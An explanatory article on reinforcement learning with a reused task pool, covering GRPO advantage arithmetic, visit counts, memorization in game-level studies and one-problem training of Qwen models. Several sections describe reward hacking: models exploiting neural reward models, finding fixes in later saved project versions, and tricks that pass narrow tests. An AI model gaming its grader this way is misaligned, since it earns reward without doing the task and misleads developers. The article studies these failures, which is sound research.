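# Repeated training on a fixed set of tasks in reinforcement learning, and how models learn the flaws of their graders

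## How a fixed pool of tasks is used and reused in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models have relied heavily on this method since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, at first for mathematics and programming and more recently for office work such as filing reports or editing spreadsheets. When a program can check the result, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

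A reinforcement learning run usually draws on a fixed collection of tasks, called the task pool. Good tasks are expensive to make, so many runs go through the pool more than once. Repetition gives the model more practice at each task, but also more chances to pick up behaviour that earns reward without the intended skill, such as a remembered answer or a trick that passes one task's tests. The size of the pool should affect when this happens, but few experiments both vary the number of tasks and measure exploitation of the grader, so much of the evidence is indirect.

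### One step of training

For a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build training tasks. They describe a task as a prompt, which sets an objective, and a grader, which determines how well an attempt met it. For example, the prompt might ask the model to fix a program, and the grader would run the program's tests.

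At each training step, the algorithm draws tasks from the pool, and the policy (the model being trained) makes several separate attempts at each one. A complete attempt is called a rollout. Because the model picks its words partly at random, eight rollouts on the same task usually differ. The grader gives each rollout a reward, in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for failure. The algorithm uses the rewards to change the model's weights, then draws other tasks for the next step. After every task has been used, training goes through the same pool again with the changed policy.

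*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the graders used to train the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 models differed by task. For mathematics, a rule compared the model's final answer, which had to appear in a fixed format, with the known answer. For competition programming, a compiler and a prepared suite of test cases checked the code. The team did not use neural reward models, which are trained networks that score text, for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale training. For general questions, the team had no alternative to preference rewards from a model, but it used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking, which means raising the score by exploiting the grader.

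DeepSeek's rule-based rewards did not constrain the reasoning that led to an answer. A rollout that guesses the right number earns the same accuracy reward as one that derives it soundly, and the update reinforces both.

### From rewards to updates

DeepSeek trained its R1 models with GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, and many later runs use the same algorithm or a close relative. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains it as a comparison of several answers to one question: the model becomes more like the answers that the grader marked as correct and less like the others. The comparison yields a number for each rollout, the advantage:

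advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The group is all the rollouts the policy has just made for the same task. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout, and a negative one lowers it. An advantage further from zero has a stronger effect.

If one rollout in a group of eight succeeds, the mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.331. The success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331, about +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets (0 − 0.125)/0.331, about −0.38. These figures follow *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) in dividing by the group size when computing the standard deviation; software that divides by one less than the group size gives +2.47 and −0.35. Some systems assign −1 for a failure instead of 0, including *DAPO* (2025), an open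 training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. The advantages stay the same because the formula removes any shift or stretch of the reward scale.

A rare success gets a large advantage. If four of eight rollouts succeed, each success gets +1, and if seven succeed, each gets only +0.38. A lone success among 16 rollouts, the group size in the DeepSeek runs, gets +3.87. Lambert's textbook treats this as a bias with some merit. A variant of GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation, so a lone success among eight rollouts would get +0.875. This variant gives less weight to hard questions that the model has only just begun to solve.

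This arithmetic doesn't depend on why a rollout succeeded. If the one success in eight is a false positive, a wrong attempt that the grader accepts, the update pushes the model towards it with the same advantage of +2.65 that a real solution would get. The push on each token can be even stronger, because shortcuts are often shorter than real solutions, and standard GRPO averages over the tokens of a rollout, which gives each token of a short success more weight than each token of a long one.

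When all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so subtracting the mean leaves zero and the reward supplies no gradient, that is, no direction in which to change the weights. (Software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) *DAPO* reports that groups with only correct answers kept becoming more common as training went on. It draws extra tasks and discards the all-correct and all-wrong groups until the batch is full. Without this filtering, a late visit to a mastered task teaches the model little or nothing. If all eight rollouts succeed by cheating the tests, the reward likewise stops reinforcing the cheating, but it does not discourage it either.

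Very hard tasks also produce uniform groups. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks with a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. At a 2% success rate, a group of eight rollouts has only a 15% chance of containing a success, while a group of 64 has a 73% chance. Training on such a task again may produce the first success the model can learn from, especially if training on other tasks has improved the model in the meantime.

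### Counting the visits

The word "epoch" has two meanings in this literature. It ordinarily means one full pass through the task pool. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) use it for a pass over a single batch of attempts. Their algorithm, PPO, on which GRPO builds, collects a batch and then makes several epochs of updates on it. The widely used training library verl has a setting with this second meaning, "ppo_epochs", which is the number of epochs of updates on one set of sampled data (*Config Explanation*). Guo and colleagues use both meanings within a few lines, reporting "1.6 training epochs" for a run and "a single inner epoch" for each batch.

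On a new pass through the tasks, the model makes fresh attempts and may find an answer or a way to exploit the grader that it has not produced before. An inner epoch cannot lead to such discoveries because it only trains the model further on attempts that already exist.

A visit is one occasion on which training draws a given task. The average number of visits follows from three settings of the run:

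visits per task = training steps × tasks per step / tasks in the pool

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, using 32 questions at each of 10,400 steps, for a total of 332,800 questions counting repeats. Guo and colleagues report that this amounted to 1.6 passes through the pool, so the pool must have held about 208,000 questions, most of which came up once or twice.

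The formula should count only steps that draw a new batch of tasks. In each sampling round, *DAPO* makes 16 rollouts for each of 512 tasks, then performs 16 gradient updates on the results. Its pool holds 17,000 tasks, so a thousand updates, or 62.5 rounds, visit each task just under twice on average. The actual number is somewhat higher because the system draws replacements for the groups it discards. Using the thousand updates as the number of steps would incorrectly give 30 visits per task.

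Other runs make many more passes through the pool. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares models after 1, 5, 10 and 15 passes, and attributes the scattered scores after one pass mostly to how quickly each run learned the response format. A pass takes more steps when the batch is small, so the step count alone is a poor guide to how often tasks are repeated. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) uses problems from the DAPO pool, with 16 tasks per step and eight rollouts per task, so one pass takes roughly 1,000 steps.

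In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of unique tasks by a reuse factor to get the total amount of training data. They then hold that total fixed and trade off the number of unique tasks against how often each is repeated.

A hypothetical training run has 1,000 steps, with 64 tasks per step and eight rollouts per visit to a task. It makes 64,000 visits and 512,000 rollouts whatever the size of the pool, so a smaller pool means more visits to each task. With a pool of 64,000 tasks, each task gets one visit and eight attempts. With 2,560 tasks, each gets 25 visits and 200 attempts, and with 640 tasks, each gets 100 visits and 800 attempts. All three versions use about the same amount of compute.

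### Three kinds of shortcut

Repeated training on a task can lead to answer memorization, in which the model recalls the answer instead of working it out. For example, if a competition problem has the answer 73, the model may learn to write 73 after any chain of reasoning, sound or not, and would still write it if someone changed a number in the problem. The grader is correct to accept 73 for the original problem, so this is not a grading error. *DAPO* rewrites its problems so that every answer is an integer, which makes checking reliable but presumably also makes the answers easy to memorize.

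Results on memorization from supervised fine-tuning do not carry over directly to reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on written solutions and quickly learns to reproduce them token by token. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found near-perfect memorization after 16 passes, whether the training set held 200 examples or 3,200. In reinforcement learning with an answer checker, the model never receives the solution. It gets only a score for its own attempt, so it has to produce the right answer before training can reinforce it.

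Other shortcuts depend on a fault in the grading. A task-specific quirk is a fault that increases reward on only one task. Suppose the task is to write a program that recognizes prime numbers, and the tests use 3, 7, 8 and 13. A program that only checks whether the number is odd passes all four. It would wrongly classify 9 as prime, but the tests do not include 9. The trick earns full reward on this task but would not help on a task about sorting names.

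A grader-wide loophole earns reward on most or all tasks. For example, an AI judge might give higher marks to any answer that begins by claiming that an expert has checked it. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described a loophole in programming tasks that lets the model find the fix in later saved versions of the project, unless the task builder is careful. This works on every task whose set-up has the same flaw. Interviewees considered resistance to reward hacking the most important mark of a task's quality, and one founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations".

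Developers use held-out tasks, which they keep out of the training pool, to test what carries over from training. Memorizing an answer or exploiting a quirk of a particular task raises the training score but not the held-out score, so a gap opens between them. A grader loophole that works across tasks can raise both scores, as real skill would, if the same faulty grader is used for both. Detecting it requires a better grader or a person who reads the outputs.

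### How soon a rare trick turns up

Reinforcement can strengthen only what the model already does now and then, so a trick has to come up by chance before the model can learn it. How likely that is depends on the number of attempts. Suppose that every task has its own quirk and that one rollout in 1,000 hits it. The chance of at least one hit in *n* rollouts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. For the three pools of the made-up run this gives:

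| Tasks in pool | Visits per task | Rollouts per task | Chance of ever hitting a task's quirk | Quirks found in all | Visits left, in all, to tasks with a found quirk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 1 | 8 | 0.8% | about 510 | 0 |
| 2,560 | 25 | 200 | 18% | about 464 | about 5,800 |
| 640 | 100 | 800 | 55% | about 353 | about 19,800 |

The expected number of hits is 512 in each case, one for every 1,000 rollouts. In the largest pool nearly all of them are on different tasks, while in the smallest many are on tasks whose quirk had already come up. With a small pool, the model therefore finds the quirks of fewer tasks, but those tasks make up more than half of the pool.

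The last column probably matters more for what the model learns. In the pool of 64,000, the model sees each task only once, so if it finds a task's quirk, it is rewarded but can't use the quirk on that task again. In the pool of 640, a task has about 56 visits left on average after its quirk is first found. The model can collect the reward again on each of those visits, and earlier rewards have made it more likely to do so.

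The advantage a rollout gets for exploiting a quirk in the grader also depends on the other rollouts in its group. If the other seven fail, it gets the full +2.65. If six of them solve the task honestly and the seventh fails, it gets +0.38, as does each honest solution. Training therefore reinforces quirks most strongly on tasks that the model cannot yet do.

The time it takes to find a grader-wide loophole does not depend on the number of tasks in the pool, because every task offers the same chance of finding it. If the loophole has the same rarity, one rollout in 1,000, but can turn up on any task, a single step of 512 rollouts has a 40% chance of a hit, and the first five steps together have a 92% chance. On average the first hit comes in the second step. A fresh supply of tasks would not delay the discovery as long as the same grader scored them.

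This illustration assumes that rollouts are independent and that the hit rate never changes, but neither assumption holds in real training. *DAPO* reports that in early runs with plain PPO or GRPO, the responses in some groups became nearly identical. Eight nearly identical attempts are worth little more than one, so late visits would turn up fewer quirks than the table predicts. Hit rates also vary from task to task. The odd-number trick might come up on the first visit, while a quirk that only very strange code can reach might never come up.

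Finding a trick once also doesn't make a model use it regularly, because one rewarded rollout changes the weights only a little. GRPO gives every token in the rollout the same advantage, so the update strengthens the trick along with everything else the model wrote. The trick stands out only after several rewarded rollouts, when it has recurred and the incidental wording has varied. When a run makes several updates on one batch, PPO and GRPO also clip them, so that the updates stop pushing a token's probability once it has moved by a set ratio in the rewarded direction. *DAPO* gives an example with the usual limit of 20%, under which a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to about 0.012. At that pace the token would need 22 rewarded rounds in a row to pass one half.

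If each task in the pool is visited only once, a quirk specific to one task gets a single round of training, while a loophole shared across tasks can get a round from any task that has it. The first hit is hard to observe in a real run, so experimenters look for the onset, the training step at which exploitation becomes common by a threshold that each study sets. The onset can come long after the first lucky hit.

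## Video games with a limited number of levels

Researchers first measured the effects of a fixed task pool in video games. Each level corresponds to a task, the score is the reward, and researchers usually call the policy an agent. Between 2017 and 2019, several groups found that agents could play the levels they had trained on almost perfectly and still fail on new ones. They also measured how many training levels agents needed before they played new levels as well as the training levels.

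### Replaying moves in Atari games

From 2013, many researchers tested agents on the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets a program play dozens of games for the Atari 2600 console. Its early versions were deterministic, so each game always began in the same state and the same moves always had the same result. Each game was in effect a single task, and an agent could earn a high score by memorizing a good sequence of moves and replaying it without looking at the screen.

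In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues tested a program called the Brute that works this way. It records the sequences of moves it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. After 50 million frames of play, it averaged 6,909 points in Asterix, while DQN, a well-known neural-network agent, averaged 3,501. In Space Invaders, the Brute averaged 1,432 and DQN 673. DQN scored higher in the other three games. In an earlier comparison under different rules, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

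Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions to make replay fail. At every time step, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous move instead of carrying out the new one, so a stored sequence of moves soon stops matching what is on the screen. The Brute's average score dropped to 308 in Asterix and 148 in Space Invaders, while DQN's barely changed (3,123 and 687). Starting each game from a random position, a common remedy at the time, works less well because the game is still deterministic after that. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning research, turned sticky actions on by default.

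Sticky actions can reveal that an agent ignores the screen, but they can miss an agent that has memorized what to do at each place in a level. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (April 2018), Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents on randomly generated mazes containing objects to collect and objects to avoid. Agents trained on only 10 mazes earned the maximum reward of 2.1 on those mazes and roughly zero or less on new ones. They still scored well on the training mazes when the team added sticky actions as a test. A repeated move shifts the agent only slightly, probably to a position where it also knows what to do. Adding sticky actions during training did not prevent the memorization either, and only testing on new mazes reliably revealed it.

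### From one level to thousands

In June 2018, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, trained agents on a single level of a simplified version of Zelda, in which the player must fetch a key and leave through a door without being killed. After 60 million steps, the agents averaged 6.97 out of 8 points on that level. On four other levels they averaged −0.45, −0.53, 0.07 and −0.58. Random moves earned 0.17, −0.11, −0.07 and 0.18 on the same levels, so the trained agents did worse than random play on three of the four. Agents that trained on four levels came close to the maximum on all of them, but earned only 1.91 out of 8 on a fifth.

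The same team then generated a new level for every attempt. Agents could no longer memorize individual levels, but they still specialized in what the generated levels had in common. After 100 million steps on the hardest setting, they averaged 4.38 of 6.87 points on new levels from the same generator, and between −0.29 and 2.49 on levels designed by people. The contrast was sharper in a version of Frogger, where the most successful agents won 57% of hard generated levels and none of the human-designed ones.

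At the end of 2018, a team at OpenAI released CoinRun, a game built to test agents trained on anything from a handful of levels to an unlimited supply. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) describes the game. The player starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the attempt, and the coin is the only reward. A number called the seed fully determines each level, so the team could make pools of any number of levels. They trained nine agents for 256 million steps each, eight on pools of 100 to 16,000 levels and the ninth on an unlimited supply, and repeated the experiment five times with new pools.

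The agent with unlimited levels met about two million of them, which makes about two million attempts. If the other agents made about as many, dividing by the pool size gives a rough number of visits per level:

| Levels in pool | Visits per level (estimate) | Training levels solved | New levels solved | Gap, in points | Gap with a larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20,000 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 32.7 | 32.8 |
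| 1,000 | 2,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 23.2 | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 500 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 11.8 | 1.8 |
| 8,000 | 250 | 88.9% | 84.0% | 4.9 | 0.8 |
| 16,000 | 125 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 90.9% | 90.0% | 0.8 | −0.2 |

(The gaps come from unrounded figures.) For the small network in the middle columns, Cobbe and colleagues call the overfitting substantial below 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000. With a larger network design called IMPALA, the gap had almost closed at 4,000 levels, even though each level came up about 500 times. An agent can therefore train on a task hundreds of times without memorizing much, if the pool is varied enough for it to learn a skill that works across the pool.

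Every agent trained for the same number of steps, so the table cannot separate the benefit of variety from the harm of repetition. Separating them would require a second series of runs in which the number of training steps increases in proportion to the number of levels, so that the visits per level stay constant.

The number of levels needed also depended on the game. In a maze game from the same study, IMPALA agents trained on 16,000 levels solved 99.2% of the training mazes but only 87.5% of new ones, and the gap closed only at about 128,000 levels. Randomness during training helped more in CoinRun than in the April 2018 mazes. For agents trained on 500 levels, replacing some of their moves with random ones, or rewarding them for varying their moves, improved results on new levels more than standard remedies such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

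In December 2019, the OpenAI team extended the method to a collection of 16 games called Procgen. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) trained agents for 200 million steps on pools of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, the agents overfitted strongly to the small pools, and it took up to 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones.

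One experiment imitated the level structure of commercial games. The agent always began on the same first level and moved on to the next only when it succeeded, so it rarely got past the twentieth. In most games it became good at the first several levels, but when it was tested on levels in random order, it had learned almost nothing about the game in general. A pool of levels like this is nominally endless, but nearly all the agent's attempts are at the first few.

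### Why training scores rose with more levels

A larger training set is normally harder to fit, and in CoinRun the small network's training score fell as the number of training levels grew. In many Procgen games, however, training scores began to rise again beyond a certain number of levels. The same pattern had appeared earlier in CoinRun-Platforms, a harder game with several coins per level. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on it for two billion steps. The average training score fell from 14.04 with 100 levels to 10.36 with 1,600, then rose to 15.15 with 409,600. The score on new levels rose throughout, from 2.22 to 15.18.

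The OpenAI team attributes the rise to an implicit curriculum. Some levels are much easier than others, and an agent can earn rewards on those early in training. If what it learns there also works on harder levels, it begins to succeed on levels where it would otherwise have had no reward to learn from. A larger pool contains more levels that help in this way and makes the agent more likely to learn skills that work across levels. The dip in the middle presumably occurs because those pools were too large to memorize in the time available and too small to teach the general skill well.

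A high training score doesn't show whether an agent will do well on new levels. In CoinRun-Platforms, agents trained on 100 levels and agents trained on 102,400 levels had almost the same training score, 14.04 and 13.84. On new levels, the first group scored 2.22 and the second 13.75.

### Two studies from 2026

In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) returned to the question using Super Mario Bros. They trained agents on 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 50,000 generated levels for the same total number of steps, then tested them on 1,000 new levels. Their main change was to vary the reward as well as the number of levels. All agents earned points for progress and for finishing the level. "Runners" earned only these points, "collectors" also earned points for coins and power-ups, and "killers" also earned points for defeating enemies.

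Runners won 9.1% of new levels after training on the smallest pool and 64.8% after training on the largest. For collectors, the share rose from 20.2% to 85.5%. For killers, it rose from 22.2% to 82.3% with 10,000 levels, then fell to 68.0% with 50,000. A level counted as won if any of ten attempts succeeded, so the rates for a single attempt would be lower. Arimura and colleagues suggest that fighting is riskier and takes more practice on each level, and that with 50,000 levels each one came up too rarely. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, a pool can be too large for the length of the training run, and the best size depends on what the reward encourages, even when the levels are the same.

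The other study, *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026), kept the pool at 200 levels and compared agents in eight Procgen games with a policy that presses buttons at random. It found that the gap between scores on training levels and new levels can be nearly the same in two games even when the agents learned a skill that carries over to new levels in only one of them. After eight million steps, the gap was 1.55 points in Miner and 1.54 in Heist. On new levels, the agents scored 5.93 in Miner, about five times as much as random play, but 2.88 in Heist, no better than random play (3.15).

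Longer runs of Heist, at 25 million steps, raised the score on training levels from 4.42 to 6.94 and left the score on new levels at 3.00. The agent seems to have only memorized the training levels, but the longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so the extra steps may not explain the whole difference. The comparison with random play also depends on how the agent chooses its moves. In Miner, the same networks fell below random play when they always took their most probable move instead of sampling from their learned probabilities.

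### What carries over to language models

Language models can also be tested on held-out tasks, and for them too, variety matters more than the amount of practice. *RLVE* (2025) reports that language models did better on 50 held-out types of generated task when they trained on more types, and that unlimited data from a single type was not enough.

The level counts from these games do not carry over to language models. Most of the game agents were small networks that learned everything from scratch, including how to interpret images. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, December 2019) put most such networks at under a million parameters. A language model has billions and can already solve some of its tasks before reinforcement learning begins, so it may need far fewer tasks to find a general method. Its size also lets it memorize far more. The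 games also involved much more repetition. A CoinRun agent with 100 levels played each one about 20,000 times, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero was given most of its questions once or twice.

Games also give agents a steady stream of visual cues. Song and colleagues found that agents trained on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog relied heavily on the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still learn to earn the target reward on the training levels. Covering the scoreboard during training raised scores on new levels by about 10%. A language model solving a mathematics problem gets no new image at each step to cue its next action, but the wording of the problem identifies the task, and that may be enough for the model to recall a short answer.

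Another difference is that the game scores were mostly sound. Reaching the coin in CoinRun is success, so a large gap between training and test scores shows memorization, not exploitation of a faulty grader. Machado and colleagues note, however, that in some Atari games an agent can raise its score by circling through small rewards and ignoring the main goal. Arimura and colleagues capped the reward for kills in each stretch of a Mario level to stop agents from repeatedly killing enemies for points.

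The maze study by Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing task-specific quirks. In some runs, they reversed the reward of randomly chosen objects in the training mazes, so that a good object subtracted points or a bad one added them. The reversals stayed the same each time a maze was repeated, like a missing test case that is never fixed, and the test mazes had none. With 20% of objects reversed and a pool of 1,000 mazes, agents scored 2.0 out of 2.1 in training, so they had learned almost all the exceptions, but only 1.1 on new mazes. With 10,000 mazes, they scored 1.6 in training and 1.5 on new mazes, so they had learned fewer of the exceptions and more of the true rule.

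A larger network could retain more faults. When the team reversed the rewards for half of the objects, which left no true rule to learn, its standard image-processing network earned 1.2 in training on 10,000 mazes and a bigger version earned 1.6. These experiments tested how many faults an agent can retain. They reveal little about how it discovers them, because an agent finds a reversed reward as soon as it touches the object, while a trick that fools a test suite may come up once in a thousand attempts.

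Little evidence from this period shows when memorization begins. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated arm to throw a ball into the correct one of five boxes. When the arm trained on a single starting arrangement, its performance on new arrangements first rose slightly, then fell as its policy adapted to the training arrangement. In the mazes, a few agents trained on small pools of levels also got worse on new levels during long training, but many others stayed steady.

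## One mathematics problem repeated for more than a thousand steps

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model for 2,000 steps on one mathematics problem, the smallest possible task pool. They tracked when the model learned the answer, when its writing on that problem broke down, and how well it did on other problems in the meantime.

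The main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba had pretrained on mathematical text. In the problem, the pressure *P* of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area *A* and to the cube of the wind's speed *V*. The pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds when the wind speed is 8 miles per hour, and the task is to find the speed at which the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds. The first set of figures gives *k* = 1/256 in *P* = *kAV*³. The second then gives *V*³ = 2,048, so *V* is about 12.70. The grader's stored answer was 12.8, which is slightly wrong.

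The untrained model could already do nearly all of this. Of its 128 attempts, 57.8% ended in 12.7 or 12.70, and 6.3% ended in 12.8, the answer that earned the reward.

Wang and colleagues found the problem by training a model on a pool of 1,209 problems and ranking them by how much its accuracy on each varied from pass to pass. The sail problem ranked first. The ranking mattered less than they had expected, since some problems from the bottom of the list worked almost as well.

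The training library verl cannot use a pool smaller than one batch, so the team filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem. With eight rollouts per copy, the model made 1,024 attempts at every step. If each copy counts as a visit, 2,000 steps amount to 256,000 visits and about two million rollouts. But the 128 visits in a step all use the same version of the policy, so they resemble one large visit, except that GRPO still compares the attempts in groups of eight.

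The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. Each row shows results from the checkpoint with the best average.

| Training pool | Visits per problem by that checkpoint | MATH500 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0 | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| Sail problem | 197,000 | 72.8% | 35.0% |
| A geometry problem about a circle | 256,000 | 73.6% | 35.7% |
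| Both problems | 127,000 | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| 1,209 problems | 165 | 73.6% | 35.9% |

Much of the gain came from better formatting. The tests look for the final answer inside a box, and the untrained model produced a box in only 60% of its MATH500 responses. About 40% of the responses repeated text endlessly. In a control run, Wang and colleagues trained on the sail problem but rewarded any answer that the program could read, right or wrong. That alone brought MATH500 to 65.4% and the average to 29.2%. Rewarding the correct answer therefore added 7.4 points on MATH500 and 5.8 on average. The corresponding average gain with the pool of 1,209 problems was 7.2 points, so training on a single problem produced most of that gain.

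### Test scores rose after the problem was solved

Accuracy on the sail problem came close to 100% before step 100, but the average test score rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. Training on the circle problem raised the average test score by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues call this continued improvement post-saturation generalization. They did not see it with the pool of 1,209 problems, where test scores hardly improved between steps 1,000 and 2,000, although training accuracy was still below its ceiling.

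At step 500, the model solved the sail problem in a few clear lines and ended by stating that the cube root of 2,048 is 12.8. Before training, it had usually worked out 12.7. This is a mild form of answer memorization, because the model kept the derivation but replaced its result with the number that earned the reward. By step 1,300, the solutions had become longer and strangely worded, with phrases such as "putting already tidings calculated match format needed".

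Clear overfitting appeared only after about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million rollouts. At step 1,860, the model surrounded the correct calculation with long stretches of meaningless text in several languages. The answer checker ignores everything before the final answer, so this text did not lower the reward.

On other problems, the same model still wrote normally. One test problem was to find the roots of (*x* − 3)³ + (*x* − 7)³ = (2*x* − 10)³, which are 3, 5 and 7. The untrained model repeated the word "Highlight" and never answered. At step 500, it found only the root 5. At step 1,860, it worked through the equation in readable steps and tried a method it had not used at step 1,300. Its overall accuracy on MATH500 at that step was 74%.

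The CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels played each one about 20,000 times and failed a third of new levels. The language model made about 70 times as many attempts at its one problem before its writing on that problem broke down, yet it improved on problems it had never trained on. One problem about a sail cannot have taught it to factor polynomials, and Wang and colleagues conclude that training mainly brought out abilities the model already had.

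An experiment without any training supports them. Putting the sail problem and a model-written solution into the prompt as an example raised the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH500, compared with 79.2% after training on the problem. The prompt helped the 1.5B model less, raising it to 59.0%. In a talk on the paper, Yiping Wang listed a 72B Qwen model and a Llama model among those for which the prompt did not work.

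### How a solved problem can still change the model

Training on a solved problem should stop changing the model, because groups with only correct answers supply no gradient. Wang and colleagues attribute the continued change to the entropy term, part of the training objective that rewards the model for spreading its probability over more possible next tokens. This term keeps the outputs varied, so the model still makes an occasional mistake.

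If accuracy is 99.5%, a group of eight has about a 4% chance of containing a mistake, so on average five of the 128 groups in a step contain one. In a group with one mistake, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and each correct answer gets +0.38. The roughly 123 groups without a mistake contribute nothing. The copies matter because, with a single group per step, a mistake would appear only about once in 25 steps.

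Wang and colleagues conjecture that the solved problem then works as a check on exploration. The entropy term pushes the model to try new ways of writing and reasoning, and the reward penalizes those that lead to a wrong answer. Those that still lead to the right answer may also be useful on other problems. They leave a rigorous test of this idea to future work.

To see which parts of the objective mattered, they removed them one at a time. The following figures are each run's best MATH500 score at any checkpoint, so they run slightly higher than those in the table:

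| What the training objective contained | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Reward for the correct answer only | 71.8% |
| The same, with weight decay and a penalty for drifting from the original model | 70.8% |
| The same, with the entropy term added | 74.8% |
| Weight decay and drift penalty, no reward | 39.0% |
| Entropy term only | 63.4% |

The reward alone accounts for most of the improvement. The entropy term matters more for the late gains, because without it test scores improved little after about step 150. Weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, has only a small effect. In this the result differs from grokking, where a network fits its training data and only much later begins to do well on new data, and where weight decay plays a large part in that delayed improvement.

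Training with the entropy term alone improved accuracy within 20 steps, but then the output became random and accuracy fell to zero. Its best score was close to that of the formatting control, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the entropy term also works by correcting the format.

The problem also needs some substance. When the researchers reduced the sail problem to the step the model found hardest, "Calculate the cube root of 2,048", the average reached only 30.0%, barely above the formatting control. They suggest that the full problem leaves more room for different lines of reasoning.

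### Benchmark answers from pretraining

The main objection to these results is that Qwen models had probably been trained on the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems from May 2025, Qwen completed none and answered 2% correctly.

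If the answers are already in the model, training on one problem might raise scores by making them easier to retrieve. The leak affects some benchmarks more than others. Given 60% of a problem's text, the same Qwen model completed 42% of problems from the AMC competition and 20% from the 2024 AIME, but none from the 2025 AIME and only 0.4% from Minerva Math, a set of university science problems.

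On Minerva Math, training on the sail problem raised the 1.5B model's score from 8.1% to 29.8%, compared with 22.1% for the formatting control. This is the best evidence that some of the gain beyond formatting does not depend on leaked answers. It is not conclusive, because Wu and colleagues tested the 7B model for leaks, not the 1.5B model, and a test of exact wording would miss problems that leaked in different wording. The gain on the 2025 AIME, from 4.6% to 7.1%, is less than one question out of 30.

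Rewards that carry no information can also raise scores on leaked benchmarks. Wu and colleagues repeated an experiment that Shao and colleagues had published earlier in 2025, giving each rollout a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 rose markedly, and it rose even when they rewarded a common wrong answer. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct gained little or got worse. Part of Qwen's apparent gain came from learning to handle the test's chat format, which it never saw in pretraining and which makes it score much lower before training.

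Wu and colleagues attribute the rest to clipping. Random rewards push a token's probability up as often as down, so the pushes should cancel out. But once the probability has risen by 20%, the algorithm ignores further pushes up and applies only pushes down, which bring it back. After a 20% fall, it applies only pushes up. A token with a probability of 0.85 cannot rise by 20%, since that would take it to 1.02, so clipping corrects only its falls, and on balance the token becomes more likely. A token at 0.5 can rise or fall by 20%, so it stays roughly where it is. Random rewards therefore reinforce outputs the model already considered likely, including answers it had memorized in pretraining.

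For a test without leaks, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems from random numbers and operations. They trained on 700 of them at a time and held back 300. The exact answers are long decimals that a model almost never hits, so the reward depended on how close the answer came:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(absolute error, 1) − 0.5 × min(relative error, 1)

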